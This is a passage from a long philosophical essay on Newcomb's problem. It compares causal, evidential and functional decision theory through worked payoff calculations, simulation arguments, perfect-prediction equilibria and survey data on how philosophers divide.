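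The philosopher William MacAskill argued in 2019 that FDT has a more basic problem, because there may be no fact about which function a physical system computes. Suppose two calculators go through the same internal steps, but the makers of one use the minus sign to mark positive numbers. Whether they compute the same function seems to depend on how people read the displays, and it would be odd if the right number of boxes to take depended on that too. He also objected that FDT treats similar predictors very differently. It recommends one-boxing if Omega simulates the agent, but two-boxing if Omega only knows that people from her country usually take one box, because then Omega is not computing her function, even if the forecast is just as accurate.

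MacAskill's best-known case involves a bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. She can see a bomb in the left one, which will kill her if she takes it. Taking the empty right one costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because a simulation of the agent took the right box, and left a note explaining this. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. If we value survival at $1,000,000, a policy of taking the left box even when it holds a bomb has an expected cost of

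10⁻²⁴ · 1,000,000 = $10⁻¹⁸

while a policy of taking the right box costs $100. FDT therefore recommends the left box, to an agent who can see that it will kill her.

A defender of FDT can reply as Yudkowsky and Soares do about the transparent boxes, where someone inclined to take both usually finds no million. Similarly, agents who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it. This is true, but it doesn't help the rare agent who does find one. However, the case requires a fallible predictor. If the error rate is exactly zero, no agent who would take the left box ever sees the bomb, so nobody dies by following FDT.

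In 2018 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had already made a similar objection with a case that involves no predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children, even though he already exists and would be happier without them. The case counts heavily against FDT, except for people who would leave $1,000 behind even when they can see the million. They have already accepted this kind of reasoning, because they too act for the sake of a result they can see is settled.

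### Letting the prediction depend on a rule

MacDermott and colleagues make the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule within an ordinary causal diagram. In their mechanised graphs, each variable has a partner, called its mechanism, which sets how the variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of the act A is the agent's decision rule, Ã. The mechanism of the prediction Y is Omega's way of predicting, Ỹ. Since Omega tailors its prediction to her rule, the arrows are

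Ã → A, Ã → Ỹ → Y, A → W ← Y

No arrow runs from the act to the prediction. If the boxes are transparent, we add an arrow from Y to A. This creates no cycle, because nothing the agent sees changes her rule.

All three theories can use this graph, but they calculate different quantities from it. The values below are for an infallible Omega and an opaque box, where q is again the probability that the box is full.

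| Theory | Quantity | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[W \| A = a] | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT | E[W \| do(A = a)] | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |
| FDT | E[W \| do(Ã = ã)] | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

So the new graph does not change CDT's advice, but it offers the agent something else to intervene on.

It is less obvious what it means to intervene on a rule. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with two players who have identical source code and face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Intervening on one player's policy could mean changing the compiled program inside that player, which doesn't affect the other. It could also mean changing what the source code compiles to wherever it is compiled, which affects both. They call the first kind of causation physical and the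 second logical.

The same choice arises when Omega compiles its own copy of the agent from her code. A physical intervention on the agent's rule leaves the copy's behavior unchanged, so two-boxing is $1,000 better, whereas a logical intervention changes the copy too, so one-boxing is $999,000 better. A causalist can therefore accept the graph and reject FDT's use of it. She can add that Omega has already examined the agent's rule by the time the agent faces the boxes, so changing it then would be too late. MacDermott and colleagues aim to compare the theories in one framework, so they do not try to refute the causalist.

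They do explain how we might measure the quantities in the table. We could measure EDT's just by watching similar agents play and recording what they win. For CDT's, we would have to assign acts to similar agents at random, from outside the system, so that the predictor could not foresee the assignment. Nobody could run that trial against an Omega that foresees even the coin tosses behind the assignment, so CDT's figures would then describe an experiment that is impossible in the agent's situation.

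### Which theory would a policymaker teach?

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often call one theory better than another without saying what they are measuring. He takes the position of a legislator who can spread a decision theory through a population, for example through education, and wants people to end up as well off as possible. His measure is E(U(d)), the average amount people would have if an intervention set everyone's decision theory to d.

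In his model of Newcomb's problem, background traits such as age, sex and education can affect the prediction, and so can the agent's decision theory, D. There is an arrow from D to Y because a theory might show in someone's eye movements, body language or brain activity, which Omega could observe. Let t(d) be the proportion of people who would take both boxes if everyone followed theory d, and let m(d) be the proportion whom Omega would expect to do so. With the standard payoffs,

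E(U(d)) = 1,000 · t(d) + 1,000,000 · (1 − m(d))

Followers of CDT all take both boxes, so t is 1. If Omega is accurate enough, followers of EDT all take one, so t is 0. Subtracting gives

E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = 1,000 − 1,000,000Δ

where Δ = m(CDT) − m(EDT) is the effect of the change of theory on the prediction. CDT does better only if Δ is below 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001. Some examples show how little influence is enough to reverse the ranking.

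| m(CDT) | m(EDT) | Δ | Average under CDT | Average under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.4995 | 0.0005 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | $501,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

We can't tell which row we are in from a perfect record alone. Suppose Omega predicts from traits that education can't alter, and has so far been right about everyone. When the legislator converts the population to EDT, those traits stay the same, so Omega still predicts two-boxing for half the people and is now wrong about them. This case belongs in the first row. The last row applies only if Omega would remain perfect after the change.

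The result assumes that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and that two theories that recommend the same act lead to the same predictions. The second assumption would fail if, say, followers of CDT were harder to predict than other two-boxers. Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, in which each agent maximizes what she herself would get instead of a population average. He proves that this theory ranks first by his measure, with CDT ahead of EDT, provided that a theory affects people's welfare only through the acts it recommends. An arrow from D to Y breaks this condition. In Newcomb's problem, personal decision theory recommends two-boxing and ties with CDT.

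Causalists can accept all of this arithmetic. The legislator acts before Omega predicts, so teaching EDT causes Omega to fill the boxes, and a legislator who follows CDT would teach it. But this doesn't determine what someone should do once Omega has prepared the box. Sjölander invites critics to propose their own performance measure. They could use the amount an agent would gain by switching acts once the box is ready, in which case two-boxing always wins by $1,000. But one-boxers would reject that measure for the same reason they reject the dominance argument, so a performance measure makes the disagreement precise but doesn't settle it.

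Wolfgang Spohn has argued that causal decision theorists should one-box because, in the relevant sense, the agent decided before Omega made its prediction. As Neal describes the argument, this holds even if she first thinks about the question in front of the boxes, because doing so only reveals a view that was already latent in her. If the decision comes first, it can cause both the prediction and the later movement of her hand. Intervening on the decision then gives $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, without any backward causation.

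Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion. Spohn has an answer if Omega is perfect, since the agent's earlier state also settled whether she would reconsider and what she would conclude. But a state that will lead to a decision is not yet a decision. If it were, everyone in a deterministic world would have made all their decisions before they were born, and we could no longer distinguish deciding from having causes.

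### Not knowing which copy you are

Neal keeps both CDT and the usual causal arrows, and changes what the agent believes about herself. A person's choice might depend on whether an old memory surfaces, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. He argues that Omega would therefore have to simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail to be right 9,999 times in 10,000. If the simulation is conscious and has thoughts just like hers, she can't tell while deliberating whether she is the real person or the simulation.

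If she is real, her choice determines which boxes she takes, and if she is the simulation, it determines whether Omega puts the million in the real box. The amounts below all go to the real person.

| | She is real; simulation one-boxes | She is real; simulation two-boxes | She is simulated; real person one-boxes | She is simulated; real person two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
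| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neither act dominates any longer. If she thinks it equally likely that she is real or simulated, CDT gives

U(one-box) − U(two-box) = ½ · (−1,000) + ½ · 1,000,000 = $499,500

and recommends one-boxing. If she also thinks her counterpart equally likely to take one box or both, one-boxing is worth $750,250 and two-boxing $250,750. EDT puts the advantage of one-boxing at $999,000 when the simulation is perfect, which is twice as much. Neal explains the difference by pointing out that two versions of her face the choice, and that each contributes $499,500 by taking one box.

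The LessWrong post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes the same argument informally. It adds a reason to think that a reliable predictor must be a simulator. If Omega could not simulate some process in the agent's brain, the agent could use that process to choose and so thwart the prediction. The argument does not assume backward causation, though some commenters objected that it does, because the simulation chooses first, Omega then fills the box, and the real person chooses last. One reply compares the agent to someone who knows that she descends from a famous person but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild. An agent can still reason causally with this kind of uncertainty about her place in the world.

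One-boxing can be better under CDT even if the agent thinks she is probably not the simulation. If s is her credence that she is the simulation, one-boxing is better when 1,000,000s exceeds 1,000(1 − s), which is true when s is above about one in a thousand.

She does need to accept a view of consciousness, and Neal assumes functionalism, on which having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. Someone who thinks simulations would have no experiences can infer from her own experiences that she is real, and under CDT she should then take both boxes.

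She must also care about the real person's money even if she is the simulation, which Omega will presumably switch off soon after it chooses. If she would not care, she would gain nothing from either act as a simulation, so she should choose as though she were real and take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a being whose thoughts are almost identical to the real person's. He also doubts that it is coherent, since people change from minute to minute and still care about their future selves. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the argument may fail if the simulation is indifferent. On the standard payoffs, though, an agent who thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated should one-box as long as, when simulated, she values a dollar in the real person's hands at more than a tenth of a cent.

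A more basic objection is that the agent no longer faces Newcomb's problem, in which she knows that Omega has already filled the box. Neal allows readers to exclude the case on these grounds, but thinks they must then conclude that no Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is possible. Strictly perfect prediction is a further step. Quantum theory does not permit anyone to copy an unknown physical state exactly, so under accepted physics Omega cannot simulate a human being perfectly. (It could easily duplicate a program on a digital computer, but Neal does not count that as the standard problem.)

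The argument changes CDT's advice but leaves the impossible worlds in its calculation. In the last column of the table, the simulation takes one box and the real person takes both. A perfect simulation would never differ from the original, yet CDT gives this column weight unless the agent is certain that her counterpart will one-box. The mismatch doesn't affect CDT's advice here, because one-boxing has the same $1,000,000 advantage in both columns where she is simulated. If a perfect Omega could predict without creating a conscious copy, CDT would recommend two-boxing as before.

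If simulations are unreliable, Omega might run several and go by the majority. Neal works out the case of three simulations when the real person and each simulation independently one-box with probability p. The probability that at least two of the three simulations one-box is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real person's expected winnings are

1,000,000 · [3p²(1 − p) + p³] + 1,000(1 − p)

Her expected payoff is largest at p ≈ 0.99983, at about $1,000,000.08. She should therefore take both boxes about once in 6,000 games, for an average gain of eight cents per game over always one-boxing. A single simulation that two-boxes doesn't change the prediction, because the other two outvote it, so a small chance of two-boxing earns a little from the transparent box at almost no risk to the million.

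The agent reaches the same p from the inside. She is real with probability ¼, in which case one-boxing costs her $1,000. She is a simulation with probability ¾, in which case her choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The two considerations balance when

¾ · 2p(1 − p) · 1,000,000 = ¼ · 1,000

Neal argues that the eight cents refute the idea that the real person and the simulations are one person who necessarily makes one choice, since they clearly can choose differently here. But an FDT follower who is allowed to set her function's output to a probability would maximize the same expression and choose the same p, so the result does not favor Neal's explanation of one-boxing over hers.

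### Discarding what correct foresight would prevent

The changes so far concern a single agent who faces a predictor. In 2000, the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy suggested that prediction could instead be part of the definition of a game's solution. The solution would be an outcome that could still come about if all the players foresaw it. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) turned this idea into a procedure.

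Fourny presents a small game as a story about a baker. Peter can give Mary a loaf of bread or keep it. If he gives it to her, she can pay or not pay.

| Outcome | Peter's payoff | Mary's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Peter keeps the bread | 0 | 0 |
| Peter gives the bread and Mary pays | 1 | 1 |
| Peter gives the bread and Mary doesn't pay | −1 | 2 |

Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, starting from the last move. Once Mary has the bread, not paying gives her 2 instead of 1, so she won't pay. Peter foresees this, so he keeps the bread, and both get 0.

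Fourny and colleagues reason about whole outcomes instead. Suppose Peter foresaw the outcome "Peter gives the bread and Mary doesn't pay". He would keep the bread, since 0 is better than −1, and the outcome would not occur. It can't be correctly predicted, so we discard it. If Peter gives Mary the bread, the only remaining possibility is that she pays. He prefers 1 to 0, so he gives it to her, she pays, and both get 1. If the players foresee this outcome, Peter has no reason to keep the bread, and we have already discarded Mary's only alternative, which is not paying.

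In larger games, we start at the first move and apply two rules:

- Discard an outcome if the player who is about to move, foreseeing it, could switch to a branch where every remaining outcome is better for her.
- When every remaining outcome in one branch is better for the player than every remaining outcome in the others, she takes that branch.

Fourny and colleagues prove that exactly one outcome survives in any finite game where the players see all earlier moves, nothing happens by chance, and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. They also prove that this outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Backward induction does not guarantee a Pareto optimal outcome, as the bread example shows.

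The method assumes the contingent free choice that Fourny attributes to one-boxers, so if a player had acted otherwise, the prediction would also have been different. Fourny and colleagues stress that this dependence is counterfactual and that nothing travels into the past.

We can also treat Omega as a player that fills a transparent box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses. Suppose Omega values the four outcomes as follows.

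| Outcome | Value to Omega | Agent's winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Full box, one-boxing | 3 | $1,000,000 |
| Empty box, two-boxing | 2 | $1,000 |
| Empty box, one-boxing | 1 | $0 |
| Full box, two-boxing | 0 | $1,001,000 |

If Omega foresaw "full box, two-boxing", it would leave the box empty instead, because an empty box is worth at least 1 to it. We therefore discard "full box, two-boxing". Filling the box now leads only to one-boxing, which is worth 3 to Omega, so Omega fills it and the agent wins $1,000,000.

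This result depends on which correct prediction Omega prefers. If we swap the values 3 and 2, we again discard "full box, two-boxing", but we then also discard "empty box, one-boxing", since Omega would rather fill the box and get 2. The two correct predictions remain, and Omega prefers the one with the empty box, so the agent gets $1,000. An Omega that cares only about being right is indifferent between the two, and the theorem does not cover indifferent players. The two correct predictions are also the two consistent histories we found earlier for an agent who one-boxes only if the box is full.

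The obvious objection to the method is that Mary is holding the bread and nothing prevents her from walking out without paying. Fourny replies that if she were going to do so, Peter would have known, and she would not have been in a position to choose. He adds that it is enough for Mary to believe this, and compares her restraint to following one of Kant's categorical imperatives. Mary is in the same situation as Parfit's hitchhiker after the hitchhiker has reached town, and a causalist will say the same about both. Mary has the bread whatever she does now, so paying costs her 1 and gains her nothing. The procedure gets a better result for both players by assuming that neither reasons this way.

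*Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) extends the elimination to games in which players may have to move without seeing what others have done, as the agent does when the box is opaque. If no player is indifferent between outcomes, at most one outcome survives. Any surviving outcome is again Pareto optimal, but in some of these games the elimination removes every outcome.

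## Is the failure a flaw in causal decision theory?

A two-boxer can accept every calculation so far and still deny that causal decision theory (CDT) needs repair. Evidential decision theorists think CDT is flawed. Others think the description of Newcomb's problem is at fault, or that an agent has no choice left to evaluate once Omega has foreseen its act.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replies that the two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, so leaving the $1,000 behind would only have made them poorer. He follows Gibbard and Harper in concluding that if someone is very good at predicting behavior and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich. Lewis prefers to call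 them "pre-rewarded", because their irrational choice does not cause the money to be in the box. Joyce endorses this reply. On this view, CDT is right about what each act would cause, and the two-boxer is poor because of what Omega did.

*Riches and Rationality* stages the exchange between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both, in a game where the predictor is 90 percent reliable. Chloe protests that the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. When this doesn't move Erica, Chloe reminds her of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) take both boxes in such a game, just as followers of CDT do. With the standard payoffs and a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, people like them win $101,000 on average, while people who would leave the visible $1,000 behind win $900,000. If being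 poor proves that someone chose badly, Erica chose badly in the transparent game. (A follower of functional decision theory, who leaves the $1,000 there too, can taunt them both.)

Lewis did not expect his reply to convert anyone. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can enrich irrational people, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined Omega instead announcing that it will leave the million only if it predicts the choice that EDT considers irrational. If neither choice is irrational, it leaves nothing. Since the visible prize is a thousandth of the hidden one, EDT favors one-boxing when the agent's credence in the million given one-boxing exceeds her credence given two-boxing by more than 0.001.

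| Suppose EDT rules out | Omega then rewards | Credence in the million if she one-boxes | Credence in the million if she two-boxes | But then EDT rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | One-boxing | About 1 | About 0 | Two-boxing |
| Neither | Neither | About 0 | About 0 | One-boxing |
| Two-boxing | Two-boxing | About 0 | About 1 | One-boxing |

Every row contains a contradiction, so this Omega is impossible. If Omega convinces the agent that it will reward a choice, that choice becomes rational under EDT. An evidentialist's rationality can therefore leave her poor only if the outcome surprises her, whereas a causalist who faces Newcomb's problem knows in advance that hers will leave her poor. Lewis considered the objection that the agent might already be certain she will take both boxes. Her credence given one-boxing would then be undefined, and the contradiction in the first row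 would not arise. He answered that an agent who is still deliberating cannot be certain what she will do.

Lewis called the result a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (2018) also holds that the taunt fails to resolve the debate. That seems right, because neither theory's guarantee gives the other side a reason to change its standard. EDT is immune to the taunt because it defines a rational choice as the one that brings the best news, so its followers can't expect better news from another act. CDT guarantees that two-boxers never expect they would gain by leaving the $1,000.

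### The onlooker

A better argument for two-boxing is that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise the agent to take both boxes, whatever he saw. To take only one, she has to reject the advice of someone who shares her goals and knows everything she knows, plus what is in the box.

A follower of EDT would even pay him not to speak. Suppose Omega is 99 percent accurate and also foresees whether the friend will tell her what he sees. If he does, EDT recommends both boxes whatever he says, so the opaque box is probably empty and she expects

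0.01 · 1,001,000 + 0.99 · 1,000 = $11,000

If the friend keeps quiet, she takes one box and expects $990,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for his silence, although Omega has already filled the box or left it empty and nothing he says can change that. A causalist finds this absurd. A one-boxer can answer that people who buy the friend's silence for less than $979,000 leave richer, on average, than people who listen to him.

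If Omega is perfect, the one-boxer has another answer to the onlooker argument. A friend who sees the million also knows that the agent will take only that box. Only agents with empty boxes ever follow his advice to take both. He also cannot support that advice with ordinary conditional probabilities, because two-boxing has a probability of zero once he has seen a full box. He has to rely on what would happen if she took both, and one-boxers deny that this should guide her. He doesn't have this difficulty if Omega is 99 percent accurate, because once he knows the contents, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under both causal and evidential decision theory. The onlooker argument is therefore stronger when Omega sometimes errs.

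### Outcomes that will not happen

In a passage that the blogger thiagovscoelho quotes, Ahmed describes the dispute as a conflict between a causal and an evidential principle of rational action. He defends the evidential one. *Newcomb University* quotes his claim that one-boxing is as certain to make us rich as fire is to burn, and that two-boxing is certain not to make us rich.

Evidentialists can attack CDT in two ways here. First, an agent who is certain that the prediction is right knows that she will not leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing, yet CDT gives weight to both outcomes. Ahmed's bet on the distant past supports the same complaint without a predictor. The second argument, which Ahmed and Huw Price published in 2012, is that one-boxers win more on average and everyone can see this beforehand. CDT therefore commits its followers to an option that they can foresee will do worse,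 and Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take the option that does better.

The argument from certainty works only if Omega is perfectly accurate. If Omega is right 99 percent of the time, a two-boxer still has a 1 percent chance of getting $1,001,000, so she cannot leave that outcome out of her calculation. She can only object that CDT gives it the wrong weight. The argument from averages works at any accuracy above 50.05 percent.

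Causalists reply that the averages mix people who had different amounts of money in front of them. For example, 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers might play against an Omega that is right 60 percent of the time.

| | Players with a full box | Players with an empty box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 600, who win $1,000,000 each | 400, who win $0 each | $600,000 |
| Two-boxers | 400, who win $1,001,000 each | 600, who win $1,000 each | $401,000 |

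If Omega is reliable but imperfect, one-boxers do better overall, but two-boxers do better by $1,000 among players with a full box and also among players with an empty one. The causalist can then point to real people who had the same box as a one-boxer and left with more. She can't do this if Omega is perfect, because no two-boxer has a full box and no one-boxer has an empty one. Her claim about what a one-boxer would have won by taking both boxes may still be true, but no actual player illustrates it. Perfect accuracy doesn't change either theory's verdict, however, as the limit argument showed.

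As thiagovscoelho explains, Terence Horgan credits the agent with "act-independent" knowledge that she will act as predicted, meaning knowledge that doesn't rest on evidence about which act she will choose. If the predictor is fallible, she instead knows in this way that her act is extremely likely to match the prediction. Horgan argues that she may then disregard the outcomes in which act and prediction differ, but he could not show that she must do so.

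Horgan put the disagreement about a perfect predictor in terms of what the agent has the power to do. The two-boxer works out the agent's powers by holding the contents of the box fixed. If it is full, the agent has the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 or nothing, so two-boxing gets her more in both cases. The one-boxer holds the predictor's success fixed instead. On this view, the agent knows that the prediction is right and has no power to falsify it, so she can either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000. Horgan concluded that practical reason contains conflicting principles, which he called a "deep antinomy".

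thiagovscoelho objects that nobody can have this knowledge. To know that an act will match a prediction, the agent must know both of them, or know a mechanism that connects them. But if the mechanism leaves her deliberation open, she can no longer be sure of a match, and if it doesn't, she has no decision to make. This overlooks a mechanism that predicts the deliberation itself. We can know that a good thermometer will match tomorrow's temperature without knowing either the reading or the temperature. Similarly, an agent can know that Omega has correctly calculated where her reasoning will lead before she has got there herself.

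*Two-boxing is irrational* attacks the two-boxer's purpose. Once she thinks she will two-box, the only aim that could justify her choice is to get more than she would by one-boxing, and the paper denies that this aim is intelligible. But comparative aims are common. Someone who takes the cheaper of two trains wants to pay less than she would have on the other. The objection is stronger when the predictor is perfect, because the two-boxer is then trying to get more than she would by taking only an empty box, which nobody ever does.

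### Could the situation occur?

Mackie thought the fault lay in Newcomb's problem. He concluded that no conceivable situation fits the whole description, and that the intended situation "simply cannot occur".

This verdict is understandable, given the ways the seer might predict the choice. The story seems to require a seer who is reliably right, contents that the choice does not affect, and a player who can still choose either way. If the seer gets information from the future, the choice does affect the contents. If the player's character settles the choice, she seems unable to choose otherwise. If her character leaves the choice partly open, the seer will sometimes be wrong.

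Neal answers that the seer need not be nearly perfect, because EDT and CDT conflict as soon as the prediction is slightly better than chance. A predictor could achieve that with present-day technology by using statistical patterns in how people choose. Neal offers such scenarios partly in response to José Luis Bermúdez, who challenged philosophers to describe a Newcomb problem in full and explain how a rational agent could come to have the required probabilities. Bermúdez had argued that none of the supposed real-life examples is a Newcomb problem. Ahmed, for instance, suggested that people may treat their own vote as evidence of how others will vote. He cited a study of students before a 1992 Canadian referendum, in which those planning to vote Yes expected a larger Yes vote than those planning to vote No did. Bermúdez replied that the Yes voters might have planned to vote that way because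 they expected Yes to do well.

Neal's scenarios require that nothing the agent knows about herself changes her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the predictor predicts one-boxing for everyone from Paris. A Parisian who knows this also knows what it predicted, so her choice is no longer evidence about the box. A perfect predictor meets the condition because its probability of being correct is already 1, and nothing an agent knows about herself can change that. But a perfect predictor is much harder to build. Neal thinks that nearly perfect prediction requires simulating the agent's thoughts, and that this changes what she should believe about who she is.

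Neal therefore has a good reply to Mackie about moderately accurate predictors, but Mackie is still close to right about perfect ones, at least for human players in our universe. Calling a perfect predictor inconceivable is a stronger claim. The dwarfs who calculate human choices from the motion of particles may be physically impossible, but their story contains no obvious contradiction. Anyone who finds a contradiction in it must think that an agent cannot really choose if earlier events determine what she does.

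Maitzen and Wilson argue more broadly that the set-up generates a regress that makes the problem ill-formed, however reliable the predictor is. If they are right, a perfect predictor poses no special difficulty for CDT, because no version of the problem has a solution.

### Wolpert and Benford's two games

Wolpert and Benford accept that each side reasons correctly, but think that the two sides are playing different games. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Let y be the choice and g the prediction. Fearful factors their joint probability as

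P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y)

Omega's accuracy sets P(g | y), and the agent sets P(y). If t is the probability that she takes both boxes and Omega is perfect, her expected winnings are

1,000t + 1,000,000(1 − t)

which is largest when t is 0. Realist starts from the other factoring and assumes that the agent can choose independently of the prediction:

P(y, g) = P(y | g) · P(g) = P(y) · P(g)

Omega now sets only P(g). If q is the probability that it predicts one-boxing, her expected winnings are

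1,000,000q + 1,000t

which is largest when t is 1. Suppose that t is 0.75 and q is 0.25.

| Choice and prediction | Probability in Fearful's game | Probability in Realist's game |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes, as predicted | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| One-boxes, contrary to prediction | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Two-boxes, contrary to prediction | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Two-boxes, as predicted | 0.75 | 0.5625 |

Her expected winnings are $250,750 in both games. If she raises t by 0.01, she loses $9,990 in Fearful's game and gains $10 in Realist's. But Omega is right only 62.5 percent of the time in Realist's game, so the two columns cannot describe the same game. Wolpert and Benford prove that this conflict arises at any accuracy above one half unless the agent is certain to choose a particular act, and therefore call the requirement of perfect prediction "a red herring". They conclude that the paradox disappears once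 we specify which game the agent is playing.

Neal objects that Realist's game omits the defining feature of Newcomb's problem. If choice and prediction are statistically independent, the predictor has no skill. Two-boxers do not need to assume statistical independence, because a prediction can be correlated with a choice without causally depending on it.

The short program in which the agent's prior state determines both the prediction and her act supports Neal. If three quarters of the agents are in state "two" and Omega never errs, the unedited program produces Fearful's column. If we overwrite the act with a coin toss that comes up "two-box" three times in four, the same program produces Realist's column. Since one causal model yields both distributions, the story doesn't leave us unsure which game the agent is in, and specifying the model more fully wouldn't settle the dispute. EDT evaluates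 acts with the first distribution and CDT with the second, so we still have to decide which distribution should guide her.

### Kosoy on counterfactual perfection

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment, thinks the trouble is in the counterfactual. We are supposed to apply the belief that the predictor is always right when we evaluate an act the agent does not perform, but Kosoy says this is not well defined. Researchers usually start with an objective description of the world, such as a program. The agent must then find every part of the program that is a copy of her or "logically correlated" with her, and imagine controlling all of those parts. Kosoy says nobody has found a rigorous definition of this procedure that handles all the standard problems.

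In Kosoy's own approach, the agent uses a form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and arrives at a subjective description that already includes counterfactuals, never at an objective one. Kosoy says she can show that such an agent earns as much in Newcomb-like problems as would be expected under updateless decision theory.

Kosoy's objection is a bigger problem for functional decision theory than for CDT. When a causalist imagines acting differently, she holds the prediction fixed, though it may then be wrong, so she never has to say what a perfect predictor would have done instead. EDT also avoids the objection, because it uses only conditional probabilities. A rigorous definition of logical correlation that gave sensible results in the standard cases could answer Kosoy. Her own solution will not satisfy two-boxers, who deny that the agent with the highest expected winnings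 has necessarily chosen well.

### Is there still a choice to make?

Mackie called the question of what to do "idle" if the player's character already fixes her choice. If he is right, a player facing a perfect calculating Omega has no decision to make, so neither CDT nor EDT can be right or wrong about what she should do.

Joyce denies that a successful prediction removes the agent's freedom. Neal cites Joyce's 2018 account of how freedom of choice is compatible with the conditions of Newcomb's problem. One of Joyce's five conditions corresponds to Neal's requirement that people who have already thought about the problem can reconsider in front of the boxes and may reach a different conclusion. These people are free in the ordinary sense, which does not require their choice to be undetermined.

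This kind of freedom is enough for deliberation to matter. Even in a deterministic world, a student's exam result depends on whether she studies. Similarly, Omega can foresee the result of the agent's reasoning without making the reasoning useless. The objection would succeed if Omega had fitted a device that moved the agent's hand to match its prediction whatever she decided, because her decision would then make no difference to her act.

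For Lewis, choice ends when the agent herself is already certain what she will do. The distinction between rational and irrational acts in her situation is then undefined under EDT, he says. Omega's certainty about her choice does not remove it, provided that she is uncertain.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, instead treat the connection between a choice and what came before it as a reason to take one box. They argue that a rational person's states of mind fit together over time, so her choice is part of a process that began before the prediction. They compare it to a golf swing, which has to include a follow-through even though the ball has already gone. The comparison also helps the case for taking both boxes. A golfer who stops her arms just after impact probably had a poor swing, but stopping them does not change where the ball goes.

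### How philosophers divide

Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports that 1,785 English-speaking philosophers took part in the latest PhilPapers survey of philosophers' views. Participants were asked, "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Of the 1,071 people counted in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31.19 percent accepted or leaned towards one box, 39.03 percent two boxes and 30.81 percent other answers. The total is slightly over 100 percent because people could endorse more than one answer. The other 714 participants skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it.

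Specialists are less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73 percent of decision theorists favor two boxes and 21 percent favor one, but the group has only 48 members, so that is about 35 people against 10. Studying the arguments may lead people to two-boxing, or people who already find causal reasoning attractive may be more likely to take up decision theory. The survey question also does not specify how accurate the predictor is or how it works, so we cannot tell how many of these two-boxers would take only one box if Omega were perfect.

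Evidence that the choice influences the prediction would persuade a causalist, but more millionaires among the one-boxers would not, because she already expects them. Suppose a truly random device selected each player's act after Omega had filled the box, and Omega's predictions were still right every time. Omega could not have calculated the result from the past, so a signal from the future would become a serious hypothesis, and CDT would recommend one-boxing to anyone who gave it enough credence. Without such evidence, a causalist is more likely to change her mind over a case like Ahmed's bet, which involves no predictor but where many two-boxers still dislike what their theory recommends.

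If followers of EDT foreseeably ended up poorer than followers of CDT when both had the same sums available, Ahmed and Price's argument would count against EDT. Lewis's proof makes such a case hard to construct with a single choice, because EDT gives an agent a reason to choose an act that she expects to leave her richer. A sequence of choices is more promising, especially one in which she can pay to avoid learning something.
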